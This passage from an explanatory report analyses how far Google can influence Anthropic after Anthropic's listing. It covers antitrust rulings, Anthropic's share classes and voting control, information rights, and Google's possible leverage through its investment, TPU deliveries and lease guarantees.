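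The ruling therefore did not decide whether Google's AI investments were harmless. It also left Google free to promote Gemini in its own products, such as Chrome, because Mehta found that other AI companies did the same and that the market was highly competitive. But it barred Google from paying phone makers and other partners to distribute Gemini exclusively, which helps rivals such as Claude.

The refusal mattered in 2026 because Google may not have had to report its $10 billion purchase of non-voting shares in advance. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act normally requires advance notice of large US deals (those above $126.4 million in 2025), but it mainly covers voting shares. The DOJ's proposed rule covered "any interest" in an AI company and would probably have given the department a month to examine the purchase before Google completed it.

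### The April 2026 investment

No competition authority appears to have announced a review of the April 2026 investment, but authorities sometimes examine deals without saying so.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote their letter about the partnership before the investment. Later in 2026, the FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The investigation concerned the risks AI could pose to people, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and is not known to cover Google's shares in Anthropic.

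### Who controls Anthropic's votes

Anthropic's shares have separated ownership from control more clearly since the listing. Anthropic describes five classes of common stock in its prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
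| F | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, including in elections for the directors that the trust does not choose. Because the trust also chooses a majority of the board, Google would have little power even if its shares could vote. If every Class N share had one vote, Google's 13.4% stake would give it about 6.7% of the general vote.

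Google cannot gain votes by converting its shares or by hiring Anthropic's staff. Rijo found that employees who go to work for a rival lose their Class E stock.

The trust may be a weaker check on the founders than it appears. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they wish as long as enough of them stay, because they can overrule the trust with employees' support. But Google gains no advantage whether the founders or the trust hold more power inside Anthropic.

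The voting structure makes a takeover by Google very unlikely without the founders' agreement, but it protects Anthropic less well from commercial pressure. Directors can reject Google's advice, but they still have to keep Claude running, so they might avoid a dispute over chips even if no shareholder asks them to.

### Advice and confidential information

Google's right to consult Anthropic's managers comes from a side letter between the two companies. By August 2024 the letter also contained at least two other rights, which the CMA redacted from its published decision. The CMA could read them and still found no material influence.

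It is unclear how many of these rights remained in force after the listing. Rijo notes that Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement with its prospectus. Such agreements often entitle large private investors to regular financial reports, and many of those rights end once a company is public. Anthropic must now publish quarterly results, so private access to its accounts gives investors less of an advantage than it did.

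Google learns more from being a supplier, because Anthropic has to tell Google how much capacity it will need and when, often years ahead. FTC staff quoted one cloud company calling its partnership a "crystal ball" for AI developers' future infrastructure needs. Chip orders could likewise help Google estimate when Anthropic plans to train a larger model.

The FTC's staff found that at least one cloud company received customer counts and weekly revenue trends from its AI partner. One had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. Nothing public connects that plan to Google, but a similar plan involving Gemini would worry Anthropic, because Google could use Claude's output to improve a competing product.

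Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which is consistent with these findings. Google could reduce the risk by keeping the staff who handle Anthropic's data away from those who price and develop Gemini. Neither company has published enough of its contracts to show how strict any such separation is.

### Pressure through money and chips

Google has lost most of the influence its money might once have given it. It can still withhold the last $10 billion of its investment if Anthropic misses the revenue targets. But that is about 4% of the sum of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September and the money it raised in November, so a threat to delay the payment would be unpleasant for Anthropic but not dangerous.

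The lease guarantees are a less obvious source of influence. If Google took over Fluidstack's leases after a default, it might control the buildings that house Anthropic's chips. This would matter most in a severe downturn, when Anthropic would have fewer investors to turn to.

Google's control over TPU deliveries is a bigger concern. Suppose Anthropic cut Claude's prices and took many customers from Gemini, and Google then delivered its next batch of TPUs six months late. Anthropic could not easily cancel the contract, and it would have to buy expensive short-term capacity while it waited.

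Anthropic would also find it hard to prove that Google had acted deliberately. A late delivery could be a punishment, an ordinary shortage or a decision to train Gemini first. Anthropic's managers could worry about this even if Google never made a threat, so it is only partly reassuring that the contracts do not mention Google's consent.

Changing cloud suppliers can take a long time. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. Anthropic could move some work faster because it already uses several clouds.

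Using this power would hurt Google. It would lose revenue on the delayed chips and reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic. It would also alarm other AI developers, including OpenAI, while it was trying to persuade them to buy TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs. Google also has less control over the racks in the Fluidstack buildings, which it does not own.

Google's potential losses make open retaliation unlikely while TPU sales are growing. They are less likely to deter small delays that outsiders would never notice. They might also fail to deter Google if one company were about to build a far more capable model than anyone else, because Google could then value a lead for Gemini more than its income from Anthropic.

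Google and Amazon are both large shareholders in Anthropic and important business partners. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, warned that if either one pulled back, Anthropic could lose revenue and investment together. Google might do so without intending any harm, simply because it needed its money and chips for Gemini.

### How the two companies have behaved

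Google is not publicly known to have cut off Anthropic's compute, limited the sale of Claude on its cloud or made Anthropic drop a product. Anthropic says in its prospectus that such conflicts could happen but does not report that Google has caused one.

There is less evidence on prices. The FTC's staff found that some cloud companies gave their AI partners much larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones, but could not tell whether other large customers had negotiated similar deals. A discount helps Anthropic compete with Gemini but could also make Anthropic more reluctant to leave Google's cloud. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google now charges Anthropic more or less than other AI developers.

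Anthropic competes with Google in coding, offers Claude through Google's main cloud rivals and has bought a great deal of computing capacity from other suppliers. A cautious company that depended on Google might have avoided these choices, so they are strong evidence that Google does not control Anthropic's main commercial decisions. Google also competes with Anthropic for many of the same business customers by bundling Gemini with Workspace.

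The search case is the best-known example of the two companies apparently wanting the same thing. If Anthropic was the company that objected to the forced sale, it helped Google keep a valuable stake. But Anthropic also had its own good reason to object, because a rushed sale of 14% of its shares could have lowered their price just as it needed to raise more money.
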